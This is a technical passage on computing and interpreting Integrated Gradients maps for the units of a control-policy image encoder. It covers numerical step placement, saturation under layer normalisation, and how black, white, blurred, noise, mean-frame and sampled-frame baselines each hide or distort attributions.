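Memory is rarely a problem for an encoder this small. The four convolutional layers of the running example produce 185,472 values per image, or about 37 megabytes for 50 blends. Captum processes all the blends in one batch by default, but it has a setting to split them into smaller batches. Layer normalisation treats each image separately, so the batch size does not affect the result.

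### The completeness gap as a check

A large completeness gap proves that the Riemann sum is inaccurate, but the attribution map can be inaccurate even when the gap is small. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, point out that positive and negative errors partly cancel in the total, so the gap is only a lower bound on the summed absolute error of the individual attributions.

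Errors in individual attributions can partly cancel when the attributions are summed, as in an example from Captum's guide to *Integrated Gradients*. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ at (5, 2) with a zero baseline, 100 points give attributions of 3.3428 and −1.3371. These sum to 2.0057, while the output differs from its baseline value by 2, so the gap is 0.0057. The exact attributions are 10/3 and −4/3, so the two errors are about 0.0095 and −0.0038. Their absolute values add up to more than twice the gap.

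The discrepancy can be much larger with thousands of pixels. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) calculated IG exactly for three classifiers of small photographs, using a black baseline. A network built from linear layers and ReLUs has a constant gradient along each of many short segments of the line from the baseline to the image, so one gradient per segment gives the exact integral. The line had about 2,600 segments on average in the smallest network and 14,000 in the largest. When they approximated IG with enough steps for the attributions to sum to about the correct total, the individual attributions were still wrong by 24% to 45% on average.

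Their exact calculation also let them count the steps needed for a true error of 5%. A right-hand sum took between 139 and 278 steps on average, depending on the network, and a trapezoidal sum, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval, took between 92 and 223. These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 steps. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoidal sum because it took fewer steps. Their exact method does not apply to the running encoder, because layer normalisation and tanh make its gradient vary within a segment.

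Another check is to compare whole maps at different step counts. For the classifier AlexNet, *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) measures the mean absolute difference from a 300-step map and chooses 128 steps. This catches errors that cancel when the attributions are summed, but it assumes 300 steps are enough.

The 5% tolerance needs adjusting for encoder units. If a unit outputs 0.41 for the image and 0.40 for the baseline, a gap of 0.005 is half the total change but only 0.25% of the unit's range from −1 to 1. Reporting the gap itself, next to the total change and the sum of the absolute attributions, is more informative.

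### Saturation along the path

Even when the integral is computed exactly, most of the attribution can come from parts of the line where the output hardly changes. Miglani and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers, Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, using 2,500 photographs and 200 steps. For each photograph, they found the first point where the score of the correct class had made 90% of its total change. On average, this point was 28% of the way along the line for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19. They then computed the attributions separately for the parts of the line before and after this point.

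By completeness, the later part accounts for only 10% of the change in the score, but its absolute attributions added up to 1.8 to 2.5 times those of the earlier part. The later part's large positive and negative values nearly cancel in the total but remain visible in the map. The full map therefore resembled the later part (cosine similarity 0.85 to 0.88, where 1 means the same pattern) more than the earlier part (0.63 to 0.80).

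Miglani and colleagues propose Split IG, which keeps only the part of the path before the output has made 90% of its total change. In their tests, its ranking of pixels predicted the effect of removing them better than full IG did, and its maps changed less when they added small amounts of noise. The removal test replaces pixels with zero, which is also the baseline value, so it may favour attributions from near the baseline. Split IG is also harder to apply to an encoder unit. A unit can pass the 90% mark early, overshoot its final value and then return to it, and a unit with equal values at both ends has no total change from which to calculate 90%.

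The final tanh also suppresses gradients wherever a unit's output $z_j$ is close to −1 or 1, because the gradient of $z_j$ is $1 - z_j^2$ times the gradient of the normalised value $y_j$ that enters the tanh. Miglani and colleagues describe a similar effect for the softmax function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. The *DrQ* encoder has a setting that skips the tanh, so attribution maps can be computed for both $y_j$ and $z_j$. The map of $z_j$ is the relevant one for the policy, because the policy head receives $z_j$.

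### Layer normalisation near black

Layer normalisation can make almost all of a unit's change happen in the first few percent of the line. In the *DrQ* code, the encoder applies PyTorch's standard layer normalisation to the outputs of the linear layer, then applies tanh. Let $h_j$ be those outputs, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for one image, and let $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ again be the unit's scale and shift. To avoid division by zero, PyTorch divides by $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$ instead of $\sigma$, where $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001 by default.

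The following derivation rests on an idealisation, that no layer before the normalisation has a bias, meaning a constant that the layer adds to its weighted sums. With a black baseline, the blends are the image multiplied by a brightness $a$ between 0 and 1. Each weighted sum in the first layer is then multiplied by $a$ as well. The ReLU preserves this, since $\max(0, at) = a\max(0, t)$, and so does every later layer. The linear layer therefore outputs $a h_j$, with mean $a\mu$ and standard deviation $a\sigma$, and

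$$y_j(a) = \gamma_j\,\frac{a(h_j - \mu)}{\sqrt{a^2\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta_j .$$

The brightness cancels unless $a\sigma$ is about as small as $\sqrt{\varepsilon} \approx 0.003$. Setting $h_j - \mu$, $\sigma$ and $\gamma_j$ to 1 and $\beta_j$ to 0 gives the toy output $a/\sqrt{a^2 + 0.00001}$. This output reaches half its final value at $a \approx 0.0018$ and 99% at $a \approx 0.022$. At the halfway point, a white pixel has a value of less than 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives the share of the change from $a = 0$ to $a = 1$ that different sums recover. The last column repeats the calculation with values of $h_j$ ten times larger.

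| Method | Toy output | Ten times larger $h_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand sum, 50 points | 3% | 0.03% |
| Right-hand sum, 300 points | 49% | 1% |
| Trapezoidal sum, 50 intervals | 319% | 3,162% |
| Gauss-Legendre, 50 points | 99.6% | 55% |

The right-hand sum begins at $a = 0.02$, after nearly all of the change, and would need about 3,200 points to come within 5%. The trapezoidal sum errs in the other direction because it applies the very steep gradient at black to half an interval. Captum's default works on the toy output because three of its 50 points lie below 1% brightness, but three are too few once $h_j$ is ten times larger.

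The map itself can look reasonable despite a huge completeness gap. Under the same idealisation, the gradients of $h_j - \mu$ and $\sigma$ are the same at every brightness above zero, so the integral for each pixel has a closed form. For the toy unit it is

$$A_{ij} \approx P_i + 5.45\,R_i .$$

Here $P_i$ is the pixel's contribution to $h_j - \mu$ before normalisation, and these contributions sum to the unit's whole change of 1. $R_i$ is gradient times input for $y_j$ at the full image, and these values sum to almost zero. The 50-point right-hand sum returns about $0.03P_i + 4.46R_i$, so it loses nearly all of the part that sums to the unit's change and keeps most of the part that cancels. If $P_i$ and $R_i$ are of similar size, both the exact map and the faulty one consist mostly of gradient times input, the simpler method that IG was meant to improve on. This is an extreme form of the pattern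 that Miglani and colleagues measured in classifiers. A final tanh reduces the second term, most of all for units close to −1 or 1.

Real encoders have biases. *DrQ* initialises them to zero, so the idealisation fits a new encoder exactly, but training changes them. With biases, a black image produces its own pattern of $h_j$ values, and the normalisation scales that pattern up too. The unit then changes mainly where the image's contribution becomes larger than that of the biases. In a simple case, the biases add fixed amounts to the $h_j$ that are uncorrelated with the image's contribution, and the unit gets an average amount. The variance of these amounts is added to $\varepsilon$ under the square root. If their standard deviation is a tenth of $\sigma$, a 50-point right-hand sum recovers about 90% of the change, and a trapezoidal sum recovers nearly all of it. Biases in the convolutional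 layers can also make ReLUs switch on or off as the image brightens, so a trained unit may change anywhere along the line.

For this reason it is worth plotting the unit's value along the path before computing any attributions. Miglani and colleagues recommend this plot for IG in general, along with the size of the gradient at each point. Plotting the values takes little compute, since one set of forward passes gives the curves of all 50 or 56 units. The plot should include brightnesses such as 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, because evenly spaced points could miss the rise and make the curve look flat.

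### Placing the steps

Once the plot shows where the change is, the simplest remedy is to split the line there. The attributions over the two segments add up to those over the whole line, so one can use 50 Gauss-Legendre points between black and 2% brightness and another 50 for the rest. This doubles the computation but resolves the change in both columns of the table.

Bhat and Raychowdhury automate this idea. They divide the line into equal intervals, measure how much the output changes across each one, and distribute the steps in proportion to the square root of the change. On Inception-v3, this required 2.7 to 3.6 times fewer steps than uniform spacing for the same completeness gap, and the preliminary measurements took at most 3.2% of the running time. Using more than eight intervals made the results worse because some received hardly any steps. On the toy output, with eight intervals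 and 50 right-hand steps, the rule places nearly all the steps in the first eighth of the line, and the recovered share rises from 3% to about 60%. The share is not higher because the equal intervals are too coarse for a change so close to black. In an encoder, each unit would also need its own distribution of steps.

Swain and Singhi instead choose the points once per network. Their method, RiemannOpt, measures how fast the gradients change along the line for 200 images and picks the points that minimise an upper bound on the error. With 16 points on Inception-v3, the relative completeness gap fell from 0.71 to 0.40. With 128 points it fell only from 0.066 to 0.065, still above the 5% tolerance. The best points were similar across images, with the gradients changing fastest around 10% brightness. Swain and Singhi attribute this to random brightness changes during the network's training,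 so a policy trained on images of constant brightness may need different points.

Recent work on language models mostly adjusts the number of steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 and chose 500 for three models and 1,000 for Qwen, whose completeness gap shrank more slowly. *XU-RS* (2026) uses 512 points for 123 baselines and 2,048 for the other five. This takes 73,216 gradients, whereas using 2,048 points for every baseline would take 262,144. The same approach suits an encoder, where only the units with a large completeness gap need more steps.

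Guided IG and *IG2* deal with saturation by changing the path, but checking the sum is still necessary. In Swain and Singhi's tests, Guided IG had a relative completeness gap of 0.61 with 128 points, compared with 0.066 for ordinary IG.

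## What a black baseline shows and what it hides

Researchers who apply IG to images usually start from a black baseline, and some do the same for features inside a network. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), for example, attributes a concept's activation in a vision model to pixels by integrating from a black image. The arguments for black come from work on classifiers, and several of them are weaker or don't hold for an encoder unit. A black baseline also shrinks the attributions of dark pixels, sometimes to zero, even when the unit depends strongly on them.

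### The argument for black

Sundararajan and colleagues note that people assign blame by imagining what would have happened without the suspected cause. An attribution method therefore needs an input that represents absence, and for object recognition they chose the black image.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a black baseline mainly because a classifier's score on it is close to zero, which lets a reader ignore the baseline. They also want the baseline to carry no signal, so that the features in the map come only from the image being explained. A low score doesn't guarantee this. Someone could change a picture of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions from that baseline could contain traces of the altered picture.

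A black image can serve as a baseline because it contains no objects. Random noise contains none either, but "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. The paper also notes that black is a valid input for an image network, whereas the all-zero vector it uses as a baseline for text does not correspond to a valid input.

### A unit's value on a black image

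Before training, an encoder's biases and shifts are all zero, so every unit outputs zero on a black image. Nothing in training pushes the units' outputs on black towards zero.

This changes once training has moved the biases, because layer normalisation then gives the weighted sums of a black image the same spread as those of any other image. If every scale $\gamma_j$ is 1 and every shift is 0, the squares of the 50 normalised values average almost exactly 1, on black as on an ordinary frame, so some units must be far from zero on black. A unit with a normalised value of 1 outputs about 0.76. Anyone who publishes maps from a black baseline could also report the value of every unit on black, which takes only one run of the encoder to compute.

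Searching for another image on which the unit outputs zero would not help much. Such an image could contain features of its own, like the altered microscope, and the other 49 units would probably not output zero on it.

The argument for a black baseline is that it contains no objects. This makes sense for a unit that responds to the presence of a gripper, but much less sense for one that represents the position of a cart or the angle of a pole, because neither has an absent state. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example of the same difficulty. A model that predicts a patient's risk might use blood sugar as an input, and a blood sugar of zero means that the patient is in mortal danger, not that the measurement is missing.

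Suppose a unit's output rises from −0.5 when the cart is at the left end of the rail to 0.5 when it is at the right end, and is 0.2 on a black image. The pixel attributions for any frame then add up to the unit's output on that frame minus 0.2. In effect, they explain the cart's position relative to a point right of centre, even though the black image contains no cart. If the cart is at that point, the attributions sum to zero.

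A black baseline for a stack of three frames contains neither a scene nor any motion, so the attributions for a unit that encodes velocity cover the appearance of the whole scene as well as its movement. The unit's value on black may also differ from its value for a scene at rest. High attribution on the floor could mean only that the encoder cannot register motion without a lit scene.

### Pixel values that match the baseline

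*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) points out that IG is a product of two factors. With a black baseline, the attribution is $A_{ij} = x_i\,G_{ij}$, where $G_{ij}$ is the average slope of unit $j$ with respect to pixel value $i$ along the line from the baseline to the image. When $x_i = 0$, the attribution is zero whatever the value of $G_{ij}$. The axioms allow this because sensitivity applies only to values that differ between the image and the baseline.

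A black baseline hides more than the effect of black objects, because each pixel has separate red, green and blue values. A pure blue pixel has zero red and zero green, so the baseline also hides how those two values affect the unit.

A unit in a cartpole encoder might compute $z = 1 - \bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the average green value of the pole's pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. If the pole is pure blue, $\bar g$ is 0 and the unit outputs 1, just as it does on the black baseline. The pole's green values are 0 in both images, and no other values affect the unit, so the integrated gradients map is zero everywhere.

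Now replace the baseline with a copy of the frame in which the pole is green, with a green value of 0.8. On this baseline the unit outputs 0.2. Its slope with respect to each green value on the pole is $-1/N$, and each of these values falls by 0.8 between the baseline and the frame, so each receives

$$(0 - 0.8)\times\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \frac{0.8}{N}.$$

Over the whole pole this adds up to 0.8. The table adds the opposite case, a frame with a green pole.

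| Pole in the frame | Unit's value | Pole's attribution from black | Pole's attribution from a green pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (green value 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Green (green value 0.8) | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |

The unit depends on the pole's colour in the same way in both frames, but with a black baseline its map is blank for the blue pole and clearly marks the green one. Someone who saw only the first map would conclude that the unit ignores the pole, and someone who saw both might think it responds only to green poles. This matters for experiments like the coloured cartpole of Dunion and colleagues, where the maps are meant to find units that depend on colour.

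Most units that use colour would not disappear completely. If $b$ and $g$ are the blue and green values of a single pixel, a unit that computes $b(1 - g)$ outputs 0.8 for $b = 0.8$ and $g = 0$. With a black baseline, integrated gradients attributes all 0.8 to the blue value and nothing to the green value. Raising the green value to 0.8 would reduce the output to 0.16. The map would therefore mark the pixel but attribute the output only to its blue value, even though the output depends just as much on the lack of green.

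Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrate the blind spot on photographs with the classifier Inception V4. With a black baseline, the map for a killer whale does not highlight the black parts of the animal. When they use another uniform colour as the baseline, pixels of that colour receive no attribution, even where they belong to the main object. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) reports the same failure on black pixels with 200 points along the line. The two works share three authors and a network, so they hardly count as independent evidence. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) repeats the criticism and notes that other baselines have a similar problem with regions that resemble the baseline.

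These examples do not show whether the classifier used the whale's black patches, because the formula gives those pixels zero attribution either way.

Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge a defence of this behaviour. A baseline is supposed to represent missing features, and an attribution map should not highlight features that are missing. If black represents missing features, black pixels should get no attribution. This is reasonable when the black parts of a frame are empty background, but it fails for a robot with a black gripper or a unit that detects an obstacle by its shadow.

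### Brightness as a weight

With a black baseline, pixels that are dark but not black get a small attribution. Consider a unit with equal weights on two pixel values, $z = w(x_1 + x_2)$, and a frame where $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.1$. Both slopes equal $w$, so the attributions are $0.9w$ and $0.1w$, a ratio of 9 to 1. Applying a tanh to the sum does not change this ratio, because it scales both slopes by the same factor at every blend of the baseline and the frame. With a white baseline, the attributions for the original unit are $-0.1w$ and $-0.9w$, so the darker pixel has the larger attribution in magnitude.

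The ratio of 9 to 1 is correct for the comparison with black, since the first value rises nine times as far as the second. But it is misleading as a measure of how strongly the unit depends on each pixel, because the unit depends equally on both. A pixel at 0.1 matches the attribution of a pixel at 0.9 only if the unit's average slope with respect to it is nine times as large. A bright floor can therefore dominate the map even when the unit reacts several times more strongly to a dark robot standing on it. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) makes the related objection that gradient times input limits attribution to nonzero inputs without justification.

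Dark pixels matter in some medical images. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to distinguish melanoma from two other types of skin lesion. They rejected a black baseline because black is strongly associated with melanoma. The difference between the lesion and the baseline would be close to zero, so the pixels that a doctor cares about most would get attributions close to zero. They used random noise instead and published no maps from a black baseline, so their objection is based on the formula rather than a comparison.

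Goh and colleagues found that attribution maps made with a zero baseline mostly failed to highlight dark objects in photographs. They describe this baseline as a black image, but their classifiers take normalised images. If they did not normalise the baseline too, it was an average colour, and their finding is only weak evidence about black baselines.

Brightness weighting may also explain part of why black baselines are known for clean edges. If the average slope had the same size at every pixel and varied only in sign, the absolute attributions would be proportional to $x_i$, and a map of them would be a copy of the frame. Slopes in a real encoder vary in size, but the frame's edges still enter the map through the factor $x_i$. The map can therefore show a crisp outline of the robot even when the unit's slopes have no such outline.

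The blind spot and the brightness weighting both come from this factor. The software has already computed the other factor, the average slopes, before the final multiplication. Saving them takes almost no extra work, and a separate map of them shows where the black baseline has hidden something. For the unit that computes $1 - \bar g$, the slope is $-1/N$ at every green value on the blue pole, while all the attributions there are zero. The slopes do not sum to the change in the unit's value, and they still come from darkened copies of the frame, so they are more useful for checking the attribution map than for replacing it.

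### When the frame and black give the same value

If a unit has the same value on the frame and on black, completeness means its attributions sum to zero. The blue pole is one example, and its map is blank. Other units with no net change have vivid maps, made up of large positive and negative attributions that cancel when summed.

Suppose a unit measures how far a bright cart is to the right by comparing one pixel on each side of the rail, $z = \tanh(x_R - x_L)$. It outputs 0 on a black image, and also when the cart stands in the middle and covers both pixels, with $x_R = x_L = 0.7$. The two pixel values are equal at every point on the straight path between these images, so the tanh has a slope of 1 throughout, and the attributions are 0.7 for the right pixel and −0.7 for the left one.

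When the cart moves to the right, so that $x_R = 0.7$ and $x_L = 0$, the unit outputs $\tanh 0.7 \approx 0.60$. Integrated gradients attributes all of this output to the right pixel and none to the left pixel, which matches the baseline.

| Cart | Unit's value | Sum of attributions | Sum of absolute attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| On the right | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

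Many researchers draw a map of absolute values, which in total is more than twice as bright for the frame that leaves the unit at the value it has for a black image as for the other frame. The bright map correctly shows that the unit depends on both pixels, but its brightness does not measure how much the frame moved the unit. A signed map avoids this misreading because it shows the two halves of the cart in opposite colours. The second frame shows the blind spot again, since the unit still depends on the left pixel but the map gives that pixel zero.

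Cancellation is probably more common for encoder units than for class scores. The score for the correct class is usually much higher for a photograph than for a black image. A tanh unit's activation can be above or below its value for a black image, and it may cross that value many times in a long recording of a moving robot. Around each crossing, the sum of the attributions crosses zero, while the map of absolute attributions may hardly change.

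### Frames outside the training data

The encoder may not have learned anything about black images, even though they are valid arrays of pixel values. Goh and colleagues call black a statistical outlier for most pretrained classifiers and doubt that explanations relative to such an implausible image are relevant. They say the same of random noise. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the blends between black and the frame do not generally belong to the training distribution, and Sarpong and Commey list out-of-distribution inputs among the common causes of failure in attribution methods.

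An encoder for control was probably trained on fewer dark images than a photograph classifier. Photographs include night scenes and underexposed rooms, whereas a simulator with a fixed camera and fixed lights may produce frames of nearly constant brightness. Training then adjusts the encoder's outputs only for such frames, so how its units behave at 10% brightness is a side effect of fitting those frames.

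A constructed example shows how much this can change a map. Let $m$ be the mean of the $n$ pixel values in an image, and suppose that $m$ is above 0.3 in every frame the policy sees. Adding $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.3 - m)$ to one unit of an encoder gives a second encoder. The added term is zero on all of those frames, so the two encoders give identical values and the policies that use them act identically.

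For a frame with $m = 0.5$, the blend at $\alpha$ has a mean of $0.5\alpha$, so the added term is active until $\alpha = 0.6$. Over that stretch its slope with respect to each pixel value is $-1/n$. It therefore changes the attribution of pixel value $i$ by

$$-0.6\,\frac{x_i}{n},$$

which sums to −0.3 over the image. If the first encoder's unit outputs 0.5 on the frame and 0.2 on black, its attributions sum to 0.3. For the second encoder they sum to zero. The change is also proportional to brightness, so it adds a negative copy of the frame to the map. Implementation invariance does not help here, because it requires equal attributions only when two encoders agree on every possible image.

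A trained encoder is unlikely to contain exactly this term, but its biases can have a similar effect because they make up a larger share of each weighted sum as the image gets darker. The dark end of the line can also contribute much of the attribution. In the example Sturmfels and colleagues plot, the largest gradients occur at small values of $\alpha$.

To find out how much of an encoder's attribution map comes from images unlike the training frames, one can split the path from the black baseline to the input at the brightness of the darkest training frames and compare the maps from the two parts. If nearly all the attribution comes from the darker part, the map describes how the encoder extrapolates. Training with random changes in brightness would cover some of the darker part, but not the images closest to black.

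Sturmfels and colleagues say researchers still debate the use of inputs from outside the training distribution. Experiments that delete pixels from an image are criticized for using such inputs too. Dimmed frames look less altered to people than frames with missing pixels, but this may not be true for the network.

### The constant-shift test

Kindermans and colleagues tested what happens to attributions when the numbers that encode an image change and the network's behaviour does not. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for images to which they had added a constant $m$. If a first-layer neuron has weights $w$ and bias $b_1$, changing the bias to

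$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$$

cancels the shift. The two networks have the same weights apart from these biases, the same predictions and the same gradients, with an accuracy of 98.3% each. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should also give the same map for both, a requirement that they call input invariance.

In the first test, $m = -1$ at every pixel, so the pixel values ran from −1 to 0. IG gave different maps for the two networks with an all-zero baseline, but identical maps when the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the dataset. In the second test, $m$ was an image of a checkered box. Both baselines failed, and the checkered pattern appeared in the attributions for a digit. In the third test, $m$ was calculated from a hand-drawn cat and limited to ±0.3 so that the digit remained visible. The cat appeared in the maps from both baselines.

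A short calculation explains the results. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the two networks, with $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$. For a baseline $c$ in the shifted coding, the difference between image and baseline is $(x + m) - c = x - (c - m)$, and each blend of the two is a blend of $x$ and $c - m$ shifted by $m$. The attributions for $f_2$ from $c$ therefore equal those for $f_1$ from the baseline $c - m$.

| Shift $m$ | Baseline in the shifted coding | Equivalent baseline in the original coding |
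|---|---|---|
| −1 everywhere | All zeros | White image |
| −1 everywhere | Lowest pixel value | Black image |
| Checkered box | All zeros or lowest pixel value | Uniform image minus the checkered box |

The maps changed because the baseline had become a different picture. If the baseline moves with the shift, from $x'$ to $x' + m$, IG passes all three tests. Kindermans and colleagues treat the failures as incorrect attributions. They concede that normalising the data to undo the shift would restore the invariance for many methods, but do not consider this a systematic solution. The calculation supports the narrower conclusion that the fault lies in rules such as "use zeros" or "use the lowest value", because they select different pictures when the pixel values are coded differently.

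Like the digit network, the running encoder can absorb a uniform shift through its first-layer biases, so two policies that behave identically may use different pixel codings. An all-zero baseline would then represent a different image for each policy, and differences between their maps could come from the baselines as well as the encoders.

Some pipelines subtract the average training frame from every image, which shifts all inputs by a fixed pattern. With a fixed camera, that average contains the floor, the rail and a blur of the robot's usual positions. An all-zero baseline in such a pipeline corresponds to the average frame, so scenery that never changes receives zero attribution.

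### Evidence from internal feature maps

The strongest evidence that the baseline matters little comes from an experiment that applied IG to feature maps instead of pixels. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a concept such as stripes contributes to a class such as zebra. It applies IG from the feature maps of a convolutional layer to the class score, with all-zero feature maps as the baseline. It then weights the attributions by how closely each channel matches the concept and adds them up over the region where the concept appears, which gives each image a single score between 0 and 1.

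To test their baseline of zeros, De Santis and colleagues replaced it with the average feature maps of a pool of random images, and then with random noise around that average. They tested five pairs of concept and class, with 200 images each, in seven layers of each of three classifiers. For each classifier, the average rank correlation with the original results was between 0.97 and 0.99, and the average absolute difference was between 0.009 and 0.027. The differences were larger in the last of the seven layers, at 0.027 for the average feature maps and 0.047 for the noise. They conclude that their attributions are largely robust to reasonable choices of baseline.

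Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for encoder maps. First, after a ReLU, zero means that a channel has detected nothing, which is much closer to real absence than a black pixel is. Second, a saliency map is meant to show where attribution falls, but the rank correlation compares how the images are ordered by total concept attribution. A change of baseline could move attribution within a region without changing that total.

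Zeros inside a network can also cause problems. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers of tissue slides, warns that a zero vector in an embedding space may lie outside the data and carry an unintended meaning. The running encoder's 50 tanh units are closer to this case than to ReLU feature maps. The result from De Santis and colleagues therefore offers some reassurance when attributing a robot's action to the encoder's convolutional channels after a ReLU, but it does not extend to a zero vector of tanh units.

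It extends even less to pixels, where the choice of baseline can matter a great deal. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which tested pixel rankings on 500 photographs, ordinary IG scored about half as well with a zero baseline as with a blurred copy of the image.

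## Other baselines and what they change

Changing the baseline changes both the sum of the attributions and which pixels can receive a nonzero attribution. For example, if a unit is a weighted sum of pixel values, $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, its slopes are the same in every image. The attribution of pixel value $i$ is then $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which is zero when the value matches the baseline. Averaging the maps from several baselines gives $w_i(x_i - m_i)$, where $m_i$ is the average of the baselines at that pixel. This is the same map that a single averaged baseline would give, so a pixel value equal to $m_i$ still gets zero attribution.

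The table applies this to the common alternatives, for pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Baseline | What "absent" means | Attribution in a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| White | Full brightness | $w_i(x_i - 1)$ |
| Black and white, averaged | Either extreme | $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$ |
| Blurred copy | No fine detail | $w_i(x_i - \text{local average})$ |
| Uniform noise, averaged | Any value, equally likely | $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$ |
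| Gaussian noise around the image, averaged | A small random disturbance | 0 |
| Mean frame | The usual scene | $w_i(x_i - \text{mean at pixel } i)$ |
| Frames sampled from data | Some other real frame | $w_i(x_i - \text{mean at pixel } i)$ |

Encoder units are not weighted sums, so their maps will depart from the last column, but it shows where to expect trouble.

### White, and black and white together

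With a white baseline, the blue pole receives the attribution it lacked with a black one. The unit that computes $1 - \bar g$ outputs 1 for the blue pole and 0 on a white image, and integrated gradients assigns the whole difference to the pole's green values. White objects now receive no attribution instead, which is a problem if the robot arm is white.

Averaging the signed black and white maps gives the pole an attribution of 0.5 and moves the blind spot to mid-grey, where the two attributions cancel. Averaging their absolute values gives $|w_i|/2$ at every brightness, which removes both the blind spot and the brightness weighting but loses the signs and completeness. In a real encoder, the two maps are also computed from darkened and washed-out copies of the frame, and training probably included neither.

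*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a more direct fix, the maximum-distance baseline, which sets every pixel value to 0 or 1, whichever is farther away. Every value then changes by at least 0.5. But the resulting image is a high-contrast negative of the scene, so it contains a lot of information about it. Nearly identical greys can also get attributions of opposite sign. In a weighted sum with equal weights $w$, a pixel at 0.51 gets $0.51w$ and its neighbour at 0.49 gets $-0.51w$.

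### A blurred copy

A blurred baseline keeps the frame's colours and rough layout but removes fine detail. Dark objects still appear in the attribution map as long as their surroundings are lighter. Sturmfels and colleagues find that blurring comes close to what people mean by missing information, but warn that it favours edges and texture, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred. The middle of a large, evenly coloured floor therefore receives almost no attribution.

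A worse problem for control is that blurring does not remove position. For example, a unit might measure where the brightness in the frame lies horizontally, $z = \sum_i p_i x_i$, where $p_i$ is the horizontal coordinate of pixel $i$. A symmetric blur spreads each pixel's brightness equally to the left and right, so it leaves $z$ unchanged apart from effects at the borders. The attributions therefore sum to zero wherever the cart is, even though the unit measures only position. The map would show the cart with a halo of the opposite sign. Blurring each frame of a stack also preserves most of the motion.

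The width of the blur is another free choice. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) used a standard deviation of 20 pixels on medical images 512 pixels wide, which scales to about 3.3 pixels on an 84-pixel frame. Because each frame has its own blurred copy as a baseline, the totals for two frames of a recording have different starting points and should not be compared.

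### Random noise

A uniform noise baseline draws each pixel at random, with every value equally likely. In a single noise image, some pixels match the frame by chance and drop out of the attribution map, so Sturmfels and colleagues recommend averaging over many draws. Independent noise in the three frames of a stack also flickers strongly, which makes it an odd baseline for a unit that measures velocity.

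Gaussian noise centred on the frame behaves more strangely. If the baseline is $x + \epsilon$, each draw gives a weighted sum the attribution $-\epsilon_i w_i$, and these average to zero. For a smooth unit and small noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average is approximately

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 z}{\partial x_i^2},$$

ignoring the clipping of noise to valid pixel values. This measures how the slope changes and contains nothing about the slope itself. With $k$ draws, a random remainder of about $\sigma|w_i|/\sqrt{k}$ is left over, and in a nearly linear unit that remainder is most of what the map shows. Averaging absolute values gives about $0.8\,\sigma|w_i|$ instead, which is a map of slopes and no longer of shares.

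### The mean frame

*Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a study of attribution in the geosciences, argues that a regression output can be attributed only relative to a chosen reference state, and recommends the average input as an informative one. An encoder unit resembles a regression output more than a class score, so the advice seems relevant. With the average frame as the baseline, fixed scenery gets zero attribution, as it does in pipelines that subtract the average frame. A stack of mean frames also contains no motion.

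With a mean baseline, IG assigns little importance to features when the input is near the usual state. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied IG with this baseline to a model of the Lorenz-63 system, three simplified equations for convection in the atmosphere. All three variables received little importance near the centre of the system's range of states. A robot in its most common pose would also receive little importance. The same study warns that a mean state which never occurs can be a problem, and the blurred average of a moving robot is such a state. Sarpong and Commey point out more generally that an average input can lie close to the data and still be highly atypical.

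### Frames sampled from data

Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced, averages the attributions over real images instead of averaging the images. For unit $j$ and a collection of frames $D$,

$$A^{\mathrm{EG}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\right].$$

Each draw pairs one random frame with one random point on the line, so 200 reference frames cost 200 gradients. Completeness becomes

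$$\sum_i A^{\mathrm{EG}}_{ij} = z_j(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[z_j(x')\bigr].$$

This suits a unit that has no "off" value. The attributions for a cart-position unit add up to the difference between its current output and its average output, so there is no need to define an absent position.

In the coloured cartpole, if half the reference frames have a blue pole and half a green one (green value 0.8), all in the same place, the unit $1 - \bar g$ averages 0.6 over those frames. A blue pole then gets a total attribution of 0.4 and a green pole −0.4, so both show up. When the poles are in different places, each blend of the input and a reference frame shows both frames' poles, and attribution also lands on empty background where the reference frame had its pole.

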